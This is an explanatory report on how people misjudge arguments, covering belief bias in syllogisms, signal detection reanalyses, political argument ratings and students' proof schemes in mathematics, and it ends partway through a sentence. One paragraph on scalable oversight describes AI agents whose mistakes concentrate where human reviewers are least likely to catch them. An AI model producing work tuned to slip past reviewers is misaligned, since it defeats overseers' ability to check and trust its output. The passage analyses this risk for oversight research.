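# How people misjudge which kinds of argument establish a claim

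## What it means to misjudge a form of argument

In logic and psychology, an argument is a claim together with reasons for believing it. In this report, an "evaluator" is anyone who judges arguments as a job or duty, such as a juror weighing testimony, a mathematician refereeing a proof, a teacher marking an essay, or a rater comparing the answers of AI systems. An evaluator can be right about a claim but wrong about how well a particular argument supports it. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in mathematics education have studied such mistakes. Some are predictable, in that many people make the same mistake in the same direction.

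### One claim, four arguments

Suppose a town's library closes on Mondays, and four people try to convince a visitor of this. The first points out that all the town's municipal buildings close on Mondays and that the library is a municipal building. The second cites a survey in which 180 of 200 residents said the library closes on Mondays. The third says she went there last Monday and found the doors locked. The fourth says he heard it from a chemistry professor at the local university.

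The claim is true, so a visitor who ends up believing it is right whichever of the four arguments did the convincing, but that doesn't mean each argument establishes the claim. If both premises of the first are true, the claim must be true. The survey is good evidence if the residents use the library, but much weaker evidence if they were guessing from the post office's hours. The locked doors could be explained by a regular Monday closure, but also by a public holiday or a burst pipe. The professor probably knows no more about the library than anyone else in town.

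These arguments differ in form, meaning the kind of support they offer, regardless of whether the claim is true. The first is a valid deduction. Under the classical definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, an argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. An argument can be invalid even if every sentence in it is true. For example, "All municipal buildings close on Mondays; the library closes on Mondays; so the library is a municipal building" is invalid because a private library could close on Mondays too.

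The other three arguments are not valid as they stand, but they have evidential strength, which is how much an argument should change the probability of its conclusion. The third is testimony, where the reason to believe a claim is that someone reports it. The fourth is an appeal to authority, where the reason is that an expert or a prominent person endorses the claim. The strength of both depends heavily on how reliable the source is.

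Whether a bad argument is invalid or valid with a false premise can depend on which unspoken premises the evaluator adds. The encyclopedia discusses the reasoning that a certain weight-loss pill must work because the television personality Dr. Oz says so. As stated, this is invalid. Adding the unspoken premise "if Dr. Oz says it, it must be true" makes the argument valid, but the premise is terrible. An evaluator who silently adds it will call the argument valid, one who doesn't will call it invalid, and neither has made a logical error. So an experimenter who wants to count errors has to make clear which premises people may add.

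### What a rating of "persuasive" measures

Researchers often study these judgments by asking people how persuasive they find an argument. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2008), in *How persuaded are you?*, distinguished five reasonable ways of interpreting that question. Their example is a traveller who has arrived hours late on each of the last three train journeys and concludes that tomorrow's train to the airport is certain to be late. One listener rates the argument low because the traveller may be lying about the three journeys. Another rates it high because of track repairs near the airport, which the traveller never mentioned. A third considers how strongly three late trains suggest that the next will be late and answers "somewhat". A fourth objects to the word "certain". The fifth would accept the reasoning in casual conversation but not as grounds for a finance office to pay for a taxi.

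To catch errors, we need to separate three meanings. The listener who knows about the track repairs is reporting belief in the claim. The listeners who look at the journeys, at the link from the journeys to the prediction, or at the word "certain" are all reporting persuasion by the argument, though they attend to different parts of it. The listener with the finance office in mind is reporting acceptability to others, meaning whether the argument would pass in a given setting, such as a court, a journal or a classroom. Courts, for example, exclude some kinds of evidence that a juror would find very persuasive.

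Inglis and Mejia-Ramos showed undergraduates and research mathematicians an argument by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that a million consecutive sevens occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. The digits of π seem to behave like random digits, and a random sequence would eventually contain such a run. Gowers called this convincing, though not a proof. One researcher wrote, of the evidence presented, "I am not persuaded at all", but then raised the rating by a category because of other research on the digits of π, so the rating mixes persuasion by the argument with belief in the claim. Another researcher would recommend rejecting a manuscript that argued this way, yet would rely on the argument when generating random-looking bits for a casual computer program. These comments show that the different readings occur in practice, but not how common each one is, and Inglis and Mejia-Ramos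 do not claim otherwise.

When someone is convinced by examples, it can be unclear whether they think a claim is proved or only probable, so a sensible answer can look like a mistake. A later paper reanalyses an interview from a 1994 study by Coe and Ruthven, in which a 17-year-old called Bill checked a statement about number squares in six cases. When pressed for a percentage, Bill put his certainty in the "high nineties". Coe and Ruthven used the episode as evidence that students rely on examples when they should be proving things. The transcript is consistent with Bill wrongly treating six cases as a proof, but also with his judging only that the pattern very probably holds, as research mathematicians do with conjectures they have not yet proved.

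### Three norms

To call a judgment about an argument wrong, one needs a norm, which is a standard of good argument to compare it with. *Normative theories of argumentation* (Corner and Hahn, 2013) traces the word to the Latin *norma*, a builder's square. A carpenter corrects a cut that doesn't match the square, and a judgment that conflicts with a norm is likewise treated as the error. But a norm can also be unsuited to the reasoning it is used to judge, as a square is unsuited to checking a curve. Experiments on argument mostly take their norms from formal logic, probability theory or argumentation theory.

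In formal logic, whether an argument is valid depends only on its structure, not its subject matter. This makes logic a very secure norm where it applies, but most everyday arguments can't be evaluated this way. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, gives the example of people concluding that a drug is safe because trials have found no side effects. The inference is invalid whether it rests on one sloppy trial or fifty careful ones, although the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to take the drug.

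Probability theory handles such differences of degree. A piece of evidence supports a claim to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Hahn gives two reasons to follow this norm. First, people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will, if they bet accordingly, accept some sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Second, following those laws minimizes inaccuracy whatever happens, as measured by the squared distance between forecast and outcome, a common measure of forecasting error. However, the norm only tests whether beliefs are consistent with one another. It does not set the starting probabilities, so two people who disagree about how often the library witness mixes up her days can rate her report differently without either reasoning incorrectly.

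Argumentation theory, the study of how people argue in real life, catalogues recurring patterns of argument and attaches critical questions to each. For an appeal to authority, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six:

- How credible is the authority?
- Is this person an authority in the relevant domain?
- What did the person assert that implies the claim?
- Can the person be trusted?
- Do other experts say things consistent with the claim?
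- Does the assertion rest on evidence?

The encyclopedia applies these questions to a student essay that cites Einstein against stockpiling nuclear weapons. The essay does badly because knowing nuclear physics does not make someone an expert on the politics of weapons, and because other experts on military matters disagreed. Even an argument that does well on its questions gives only provisional support. The philosopher Douglas Walton, quoted in *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010), describes such arguments as carrying "a weight of plausibility" that a respondent should not accept uncritically. The questions help an evaluator find weak spots but do not establish how far a bad answer should lower a rating. Hahn argues for using probability largely on the grounds that a theory of good argument must be able to weigh reasons as well as classify them.

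The norms can disagree about the same judgment. In the example of the chemistry professor, the argument is invalid by the standard of logic. It also fails the second critical question, since library hours lie outside chemistry. But it has a little force by the standard of probability, because someone who lives in the town is somewhat more likely to say that the library closes on Mondays if it does. A visitor who calls the argument weak but not worthless is therefore wrong if the question was about validity, but right if it was about evidence.

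Evaluators also have their own norms. Cusimano and Lombrozo report in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* that people vary in how far they endorse scientific standards such as impartiality and belief based on evidence, and that they sometimes approve of biased thinking. Someone who departs from the experimenter's norm may therefore have rejected it rather than failed to follow it. Rejecting the norm does not make the judgment correct, but it changes what would fix it. A lesson in probability, for example, is little use to someone who understands the rule but thinks loyalty to a friend matters more.

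Outside deduction, an argument's form does not settle its strength, which calls into question the idea of misjudging a form. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) matched supposed fallacies with widely accepted arguments of the same structure. They did this for circular arguments, slippery slopes and arguments from ignorance (nobody has shown otherwise, so it is true). No single level of credit is therefore correct for all testimony or all statistics, and trusting one witness more than another is not in itself an error. The error must be something like repeatedly giving arguments of one form more or less credit than their strength warrants, because of their form.

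### Bayes' rule and the size of an argument's effect

Probability theory puts a number on evidential strength. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence *e* for a claim *C* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

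odds of *C* after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds of *C* before it

or, written out,

P(*C* | *e*) / P(not-*C* | *e*) = [P(*e* | *C*) / P(*e* | not-*C*)] × [P(*C*) / P(not-*C*)]

The woman who found the doors locked might be vague about days of the week, so that the chance of her giving this report is 0.6 if the library closes on Mondays and 0.2 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 3. A visitor with no idea either way starts at odds of 1 to 1 and should move to 3 to 1, or 75%. A visitor from a country where libraries rarely close on Mondays, who starts at 1 to 9, or 10%, should move to 3 to 9, or 25%.

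Both have given the report the weight it deserves, but one now thinks the library probably closes on Mondays and the other still thinks it probably doesn't. An experimenter who recorded only their final opinions might accuse the second of ignoring a witness. The opposite confusion arises with claims that people already accept. Someone who starts out 99% confident should end at about 99.7%, a change that most rating scales would not register, though the argument is as strong as before.

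The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) distinguishes total evidence, which is reflected in how probable a claim is overall, from incremental evidence, which is what a new item adds. In its example, about 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on January 1, 2000 died during that year, so a randomly chosen one had a 0.9% chance of dying. Learning that the person was 75 or older multiplies the odds of death by about ten but raises the probability to only 8.2%. The evidence is strong, but the claim that the person died is still improbable, and someone who considers only one of these facts will misjudge the other.

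### What counts as a systematic error

A systematic error is one that recurs in the same direction. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, describe how research on judgment came to use "bias" for a systematic deviation from a supposed norm, and Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, define biased reasoning in much the same way. Researchers therefore need a norm they can defend before they can find a bias, and an argument's popularity is not enough. Social psychologists have often sorted arguments into strong and weak by testing them on people beforehand, but Hahn objects that this shows which arguments a group found strong without showing whether the group was right.

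Some experiments from the 1960s come close to the ideal. Researchers described two bags of coloured chips, such as one with 60% red and 40% blue and the other with the proportions reversed. They drew chips from one bag and asked people how likely that bag was to be the mostly red one. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. After three red chips, starting from even odds, the correct odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. People's estimates generally moved in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern researchers named conservatism.

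Bayes' rule gives an exact answer here, and people's errors share a direction, but the errors are still hard to interpret. Hahn and Harris recount that people tended to think the two bags would produce more similar samples than they really would. Given their own estimates of the evidence, their reasoning was closer to Bayes' rule than it looked. Part of the mistake therefore came from misjudging the evidence, and training people to make better estimates reduced it. Conservatism also does not mean that people are cautious in general. In several studies, participants who had to pay for each further piece of information bought too little and in that sense jumped to conclusions, although other studies found the reverse.

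When arguments are presented in words, the experimenter must also separate the effect of an argument's form from the effects of its other features. One way is to keep the content fixed and vary the form, for example by supporting the same claim about the library with a survey in one version and a witness in the other. A difference in ratings then cannot come from how believable the claim is. It may still come from a real difference in strength, so the two versions need likelihood ratios that match or differ by a known amount. The reverse design keeps the form fixed and varies the content. If people accept an invalid pattern when its conclusion is familiar and reject the same pattern when its conclusion is odd, something other than validity is influencing their judgments. Further analysis can separate sensitivity, which is how well people tell good arguments from bad, from response bias, which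 is their general readiness to accept arguments of either sort.

The direction of errors matters when someone averages many judgments. Suppose the right answer is 75% and individual evaluators scatter around it with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 judgments will typically be off by about 2 points (20 divided by the square root of 100), and the average of 10,000 by about 0.2. If every evaluator also leans 10 points too low, the average settles at 65%, and adding evaluators makes that figure look more precise without correcting it.

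The same thing happens with voting. If each of 101 independent judges has a 60% chance of being right about an argument, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the argument is of a kind that fools people, so that each judge has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

Random error can look like bias near the ends of a scale, where it can pull the average towards the middle. Someone whose considered estimate is 95%, for example, can err downwards by thirty points but upwards by only five, because probabilities stop at 100%. Hahn and Harris note that such error may account for some of the conservatism in the experiments with chips.

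The same distinction appears in work on scalable oversight, which aims to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully check. The proposal in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats a human judge as a source of answers that vary at random each time the judge is asked. Asking often enough deals with this variation but not with systematic errors, which the proposal must also handle. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that the problem will be worse when AI agents do AI safety research. Optimisation would concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share weights and training data may also make correlated mistakes, so a second agent's agreement could be weaker evidence than a second person's.

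## Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believed

Belief bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge an argument better because one already believes its conclusion. Deductive arguments are useful for studying this error because their validity does not depend on whether anyone believes the conclusion. When experimenters keep an argument's form fixed but replace a conclusion people believe with one they don't, people's judgments of validity usually change.

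### The cigarette syllogisms

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, ran the three experiments that most later work builds on. They used syllogisms, which are arguments whose two premises and conclusion relate three categories. In the first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic read four passages of about 80 words, written like current-affairs articles and containing the premises. The students had to assume that everything in a passage was true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. Each student judged one argument of each of four types. These are the versions about smoking, with "cheap" in place of the original "inexpensive":

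| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

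Invalid arguments are hardest to see through when their conclusions are believable. One such argument starts from the premises that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and concludes that some addictive things are not cigarettes. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive products and cheap cigarettes also existed, both premises would be true but the conclusion would be false, because every addictive thing would be a cigarette. The conclusion is true in the real world, but for reasons unrelated to the premises.

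The percentages of students who accepted each type of argument were:

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Invalid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 92 | 46 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 66 | 62 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 67 | 53 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted the invalid argument just as often as the valid one when the conclusion was believable. When it was unbelievable, fewer than half accepted even the valid argument. They were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% when they conflicted.

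The later experiments tested some explanations other than faulty reasoning. Students might have lost track of the premises in the passages, so the second experiment gave one group the premises alone. Having to explain an answer might have changed it, so another group was not asked to explain. Neither change made a detectable difference. Students might also have misunderstood the question and answered whether the conclusion was true. The third experiment therefore told them to say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the information given, and repeated this at the end of the instructions. Even so, 67% accepted the invalid argument with a believable conclusion, compared with 66% in the second experiment, which used milder wording.

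Evans and colleagues also recorded what students said while solving the problems or explaining their answers. Across the three experiments, students who mentioned both premises of a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion accepted it 79% of the time, and those who didn't accepted it 31% of the time. The same person seems to follow logic on one problem and belief on the next, rather than always relying on one or the other. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other.

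### Worse reasoning or a lower bar

The obvious way to measure how well the students told valid from invalid arguments is to subtract the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones. The difference was 0 percentage points for believable conclusions and 38 for unbelievable ones in the first experiment, 20 and 49 in the second, and 24 and 47 in the third. By this measure, people reason worse about conclusions they believe, and most theories of belief bias have tried to explain why.

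Evans and colleagues found little support in their recordings for the explanation that people accept conclusions they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. Students who began with the conclusion went on to consider a premise in 31% of the think-aloud reports when the conclusion was unbelievable, and in 27% when it was believable. That difference is too small to explain such different acceptance rates. Under a rival theory, people imagine a situation that fits the premises, and look for a counterexample only if the conclusion seems false to them.

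In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit used signal detection theory to argue that belief might not affect the quality of reasoning at all. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) explains their argument. The theory assumes that the evaluator has an impression of how strong each argument is. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The evaluator sets a threshold and accepts any argument that seems stronger than that. Sensitivity is the difference between the average perceived strength of valid and invalid arguments, while response bias depends on where the evaluator sets the threshold.

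Comparing the percentages of valid and invalid arguments that people accept confuses how well they tell the two apart with how readily they accept arguments. Suppose an evaluator's impressions of valid and invalid arguments follow normal curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. If she sets her bar for acceptance halfway between the averages, she accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If she lowers the bar by one and a half standard deviations, she accepts 98% and 84%, a gap of only 14 points. She still tells the arguments apart equally well, but the smaller gap makes her look much worse.

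Signal detection theory measures sensitivity by a quantity called d′ (read "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of valid arguments accepted) − z(share of invalid arguments accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For believable conclusions in the first experiment, both shares are 92%, so d′ is 0. For unbelievable conclusions, d′ is z(46%) − z(8%), which is −0.100 + 1.405, or about 1.30. In the second experiment, d′ is 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. In the third, the values are 0.90 and 1.63.

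So the difference remains in these data even after allowing for the bar. The figures are shaky, though. If we treat all the answers as independent, each difference in d′ is only about twice its standard error. Pooling answers from different people can also distort d′. Trippas and colleagues give an example of two people who each have a d′ of 1. The stricter one accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, and the more lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. Their average acceptance rates imply a d′ of only 0.76. If people differ more in where they put the bar for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling will make them look less sensitive to logic when the conclusion is believable, even if they aren't.

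### What confidence ratings add

A yes-or-no experiment yields just one pair of acceptance rates, for valid and invalid arguments, when conclusions are believable, and one pair when they are unbelievable. Dube, Rotello and Heit also asked people how confident they were, on a scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". An analyst can count only the "very sure valid" answers as acceptances, as if the person had used a very strict standard, then also count the slightly less confident ones, and so on down the scale. Each step gives another pair of rates. Plotting the rates for valid arguments against those for invalid arguments produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

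If the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lie on the same curve, people distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases, and belief changes only how readily they call an argument valid. If one set of points lies on a higher curve, people distinguish them better in that case. In Dube, Rotello and Heit's data, the points lay on a single curve. The curve was lopsided, which suggested that impressions of valid arguments vary more than impressions of invalid ones. The formula for d′ assumes that they vary equally, so researchers might have to redo some thirty years of experiments with confidence ratings.

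Trippas and colleagues checked both findings against 22 data sets from 993 people, using a model that allowed for differences between people and between kinds of syllogism instead of pooling all the answers. The curves showed no clear lopsidedness. When the researchers deliberately ignored the differences between people, the lopsidedness returned for unbelievable conclusions, so pooling had produced at least some of it. Researchers can therefore reanalyse yes-or-no answers from the older experiments with d′, as long as they model individuals.

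Average sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with largely overlapping 95% intervals (0.46 to 0.78 and 0.52 to 0.83). The Bayes factor was 7.34 in favour of practically no difference, so someone who started at even odds between that and a difference of unknown size would now favour practically no difference by about 7 to 1.

On average, Dube, Rotello and Heit seem to be right that belief mostly changes how readily people accept an argument. But an average effect of zero on accuracy can hide effects in opposite directions. In one of the 22 data sets, 182 people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The 111 who solved at least one puzzle had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For the 71 who solved none, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55. More reflective people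 apparently reason better when they find a conclusion unbelievable. The difficulty of the problem may matter too. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones.

Evans and colleagues gave each student four or eight problems, while people in the 22 later data sets judged at least 32. Trippas and colleagues suggest that people may tackle problems differently when they expect many of them. The difference in the 1983 data could therefore be partly real.

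It is also hard to tell whether people lower the bar for arguments with believable conclusions or find those arguments stronger. If believability made valid and invalid arguments seem stronger by the same amount, the acceptance rates would be the same as if people had lowered the bar. In *Belief bias is response bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) tried to separate the two explanations with an extended model and an experiment that varied believability between groups of people. The groups set different bars but did not differ in how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones, and the researchers concluded that people lower the bar.

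Even as a response bias, the effect is harmful, because a student who lowers her standard for conclusions she likes still accepts invalid arguments, and errs in a predictable direction. But the likely remedy is different for a response bias. Practice at logic might make her better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones without changing her standard, whereas comparing arguments with one another may remove the need for one. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) supports this second idea. It asked people which of two syllogisms shown side by side was valid, and found no evidence of belief bias.

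### Political arguments

Most people care more about political conclusions than about the conclusions of these syllogisms, and they disagree about which political conclusions are true. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) asked whether belief bias also affects how people judge the logic of political arguments. They found that people rated arguments as more logically sound when the conclusions fitted their ideology, according to Quartararo's *Influences of Evidence, Beliefs, and Emotion* (2021).

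Most political arguments aren't deductive, however, so validity is the wrong norm for them. Stanovich and West (1997) instead used expert opinion as the norm in their Argument Evaluation Test. Participants judged the strength of one-sentence arguments made in a conversation, and eight philosophy experts rated the same arguments. According to Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, participants' beliefs predicted their ratings more strongly than the quality of the arguments did. Philosophers are presumably better judges of argument than most people, but Hahn's objection to letting a test audience decide which arguments are strong applies to them too.

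Deans-Browne and colleagues used longer arguments, like those people meet on social media, in their Everyday Belief Bias Task. They analysed answers from 152 people in the United States. Each person first rated eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal or that cancel culture is bad for society, on a seven-point scale from extremely false to extremely true. Each person then rated the quality of one argument about each claim, on a six-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. Half of the arguments supported the claim and half opposed it.

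Each person saw eight arguments, all 75 words long. Four were "good", meaning that they summarised established arguments from the public debate. The good argument for legal abortion was that *Roe v. Wade* had balanced a woman's right to bodily autonomy against an unborn child's right to life by requiring abortions to take place before the child could survive outside the womb. Two arguments were "inconsistent", with a point for the other side placed between points for the conclusion. In the abortion version, the points in favour were women's health and bodily autonomy, and the point between them was the worry that abortion makes human lives seem disposable. The last two relied mainly on an endorsement. In one, the main reason for keeping abortion legal was that Joe Biden, then the president, supported abortion rights.

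On average, people rated good arguments 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones 0.66 points higher than endorsements. Each extra point of belief in a claim raised the ratings of arguments for it by 0.30 and lowered the ratings of arguments against it by 0.35. Deans-Browne and colleagues average these two effects and multiply by six, the distance between the ends of the belief scale, to get a difference of 1.95 points across the full scale. That is larger than the 1.45-point difference between good arguments and endorsements. They found no sign that the effect of belief depended on the kind of argument.

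People could clearly tell these arguments apart, and they also favoured their own side. It is harder to say whether belief matters more than quality, because the answer depends on how widely each one varies. The difference of 1.95 points is between someone who finds a claim extremely true and someone who finds it extremely false. For two people one point apart on the belief scale, the difference is a third of a point. The difference between good and inconsistent arguments is about as large as the effect of moving two and a half points on that scale. The researchers could also have made the effect of quality larger by writing worse arguments.

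The effect of belief seems robust. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* covers three experiments with tasks of this kind, and the largest effect of belief again exceeded the largest effect of quality. Deans-Browne and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, it made no difference whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments, which suggests that people were not just adjusting their ratings to match beliefs they had already stated. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, then repeated the task with 112 people, using only good and inconsistent arguments. The difference in quality changed ratings by 0.68 points, while going from one end of the belief scale to the other changed them by about 1.2 points.

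That study also tested a possible explanation for the effect. An argument for a view you share might remind you of other points in favour of that view, and you might give the argument credit for them. If so, you should later be more likely to think you had read points that support your view, whether or not they were in the argument. A surprise memory test did not show this pattern consistently, and the researchers concluded that memory could not explain the effect.

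Belief appeared to have less influence in three experiments by Quartararo, in which a total of 360 people rated the strength of evidence in transcripts of conversations. Most responded to how strong the evidence was, and only a small minority tended to go by their beliefs.

### Whether the low rating for endorsements is a mistake

The endorsers in the Everyday Belief Bias Task were real celebrities, politicians and organisations. Many such endorsements are very weak evidence, so the task doesn't show that people undervalue authority. A president has no special expertise on whether abortion should be legal, so the Biden argument fails one of the critical questions from argumentation theory. The argument is also weak by the standard of probability. If a Democratic president would almost certainly support abortion rights whether or not abortion should be legal, the likelihood ratio of his support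 is close to 1, and his support should change almost nobody's mind. An expert's word on a question within her field can be much stronger evidence, but these ratings don't show how people treat it.

Rating the inconsistent arguments above the endorsements is also defensible. Deans-Browne and colleagues find this result somewhat surprising but acknowledge that the conflicting statements in an inconsistent argument could all be true. For example, abortion could protect women's health and also encourage people to see some lives as disposable. Someone who mentions both has made a muddled case, or perhaps conceded a point, but has still given reasons for the conclusion, whereas an endorsement with a likelihood ratio near 1 gives almost none.

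### When prior belief may affect a rating

The effect of belief itself looks more like an error. The two visitors to the library started with different opinions but gave the witness the same weight. If a rating of quality is supposed to measure how strong the evidence is, believing the conclusion is not in itself a reason to rate the argument higher.

Still, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, citing a Bayesian model by Hahn and Oaksford, point out that it can be rational for prior belief to affect how people judge an argument. Prior belief can reasonably affect how far someone trusts a source. Suppose two readers think a commentator is equally likely to be careful and always right, or careless and right only half the time, by chance. The commentator then asserts a claim that the first reader considers 90% likely and the second 10% likely. By Bayes' rule, the first should now be 64% confident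 that the commentator is careful, and the second only 17%.

Both readers should still give the assertion itself the same weight. They started with the same view of the commentator, so for both the assertion is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. But they should weigh what the commentator says next differently. On an unrelated yes-or-no question, the first reader should multiply the odds that the commentator's answer is correct by 4.6, and the second by only 1.4. So if an argument opens with a statement you find implausible, you may reasonably put less trust in the facts that follow.

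Readers can also disagree about the premises. Someone who doubts that women denied abortions suffer worse health will think less of an argument that relies on this, and may oppose legal abortion partly because of the same doubt. Similarly, a reader who strongly values bodily autonomy has a reason both to believe the claim and to find the argument strong. The experiments measured people's beliefs but did not change them, so those beliefs and their ratings of the arguments may both reflect something else about the person.

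The defence no longer applies when two people agree about the source, the premises and how far the premises support the conclusion, yet rate the argument differently because only one of them likes the conclusion. Researchers could find out how often this happens only by asking about each of those things separately and checking whether belief in the conclusion still predicted the rating. Deans-Browne and colleagues leave open whether people's beliefs affected how trustworthy and expert they found the endorsers, so we can't say how much of the 1.95 points is bias.

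### Why the defence fails for validity

A Bayesian who disbelieves the conclusion of a valid argument should doubt its premises. The conclusion is true whenever all the premises are true, so it must be at least as probable as the premises taken together. If you think there is a 2% chance that some cigarettes are not addictive, you should give at most a 2% chance to the combination of "no addictive things are cheap" and "some cigarettes are cheap". You could rightly say that the argument fails to prove its conclusion, but the conclusion still follows from the premises. Evans and colleagues asked the students whether the conclusion followed, and told them to assume that the premises were true.

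Doubts about the premises can't excuse the opposite error of accepting an invalid argument for a believable conclusion, because the students who did so disputed nothing in the argument. They needed to notice that the conclusion could be false even if the premises were true, and this doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is actually true.

Disbelief in a conclusion properly counts against an argument's validity only when you know that the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument must then be invalid, even if you can't find the flaw, which is how mathematicians can use a counterexample to reject a proof. But the students had only agreed to suppose that the premises were true.

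A better defence of belief bias is that someone who finds it hard to tell whether an argument is valid might reasonably rely on experience, and in everyday life arguments for true conclusions may be valid more often than arguments for false ones. The expected difference need not be extreme. According to the signal detection model, the thresholds for calling an argument valid implied by the second experiment would produce the most correct answers for someone who expected 62% of arguments with believable conclusions to be valid, and 36% of those with unbelievable conclusions.

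In the experiments, exactly half of the arguments with believable conclusions were valid, as were exactly half of those with unbelievable conclusions, so believability did not indicate validity. The instructions also asked only what followed from the passage. Judging the reasoning by its conclusion may work well on average, but it can't identify bad arguments for true conclusions, which a teacher has to do when marking students' proofs of a known theorem.

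## Examples, pictures and famous names in mathematics

A proof in mathematics is a valid deductive argument from agreed assumptions. Checking examples can't prove a claim about infinitely many numbers, because the next number might be an exception.

The expression 1141n² + 1 is a perfect square for some positive whole numbers n, but all of them are larger than 10²⁵. For n = 1, it equals 1142, which lies between 33² and 34². A computer testing a billion values a second would need more than 300 million years to reach 10²⁵, and every result up to then would fit the false claim that the expression is never a perfect square. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2014) reports that researchers in mathematics education often show students this case to discourage them from trusting examples.

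A short argument can settle infinitely many cases. One example is the proof that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. Any odd number of objects can be arranged in pairs with one left over. When two such groups are combined, the two leftover objects make another pair, so the total is even.

### What students find convincing

In an influential 1998 paper, Harel and Sowder sorted the ways students become certain of a mathematical claim into "proof schemes". Weber and colleagues illustrate three of them with the claim about odd numbers. A student with an authoritarian proof scheme believes it because the textbook says so. A student with an empirical proof scheme tries 3 + 5, 7 + 7 and a few others, and is satisfied when every sum is even. A student with a deductive proof scheme wants something like the argument about pairs. Harel and Sowder thought teachers should move students towards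 the deductive scheme, because they took it to be the one mathematicians use.

Healy and Hoyles (2000) asked nearly 2,500 high-attaining secondary students in the United Kingdom to prove two algebra claims, one familiar and one unfamiliar. For the familiar claim, 34% of answers only checked examples, as did 43% for the unfamiliar one. Most students knew that examples have limits. They would mostly use empirical arguments themselves, but they expected a teacher to give formal algebra the best mark. Segal (1999) found that first-year undergraduates consistently rated empirical arguments as highly persuasive, including one that checked a single example.

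A single example almost never proves a general claim, but Segal's students were rating how persuasive arguments were, not whether they were valid. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, describe later work, including Segal's own, in which many students called empirical arguments convincing but invalid. Holding both views is defensible, but students were more clearly mistaken about arguments that looked like proofs, which they tended to call valid whether or not they were. Selden and Selden (2003) also found that students did no better than chance at telling a correct proof from invalid arguments that resembled one, although they improved considerably when an interviewer encouraged them to reflect.

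As students advance, they seem to stop offering examples as proofs. When Iannone and Inglis (2010) asked 76 mathematics undergraduates to write four proofs, only 2 of the 221 attempts were empirical. It is less clear that people outgrow the authoritarian scheme, in which they accept a claim because an authority supports it.

### Gowers, Littlewood and a textbook

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, tested whether an author's name makes an argument more persuasive. For their first experiment, they recruited 190 research mathematicians in Australia and Britain and 194 undergraduates from three highly ranked British universities. Participants read three arguments online and rated each on a slider from 0% (not persuaded) to 100% (totally persuaded). For each argument, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see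 or not see where it came from.

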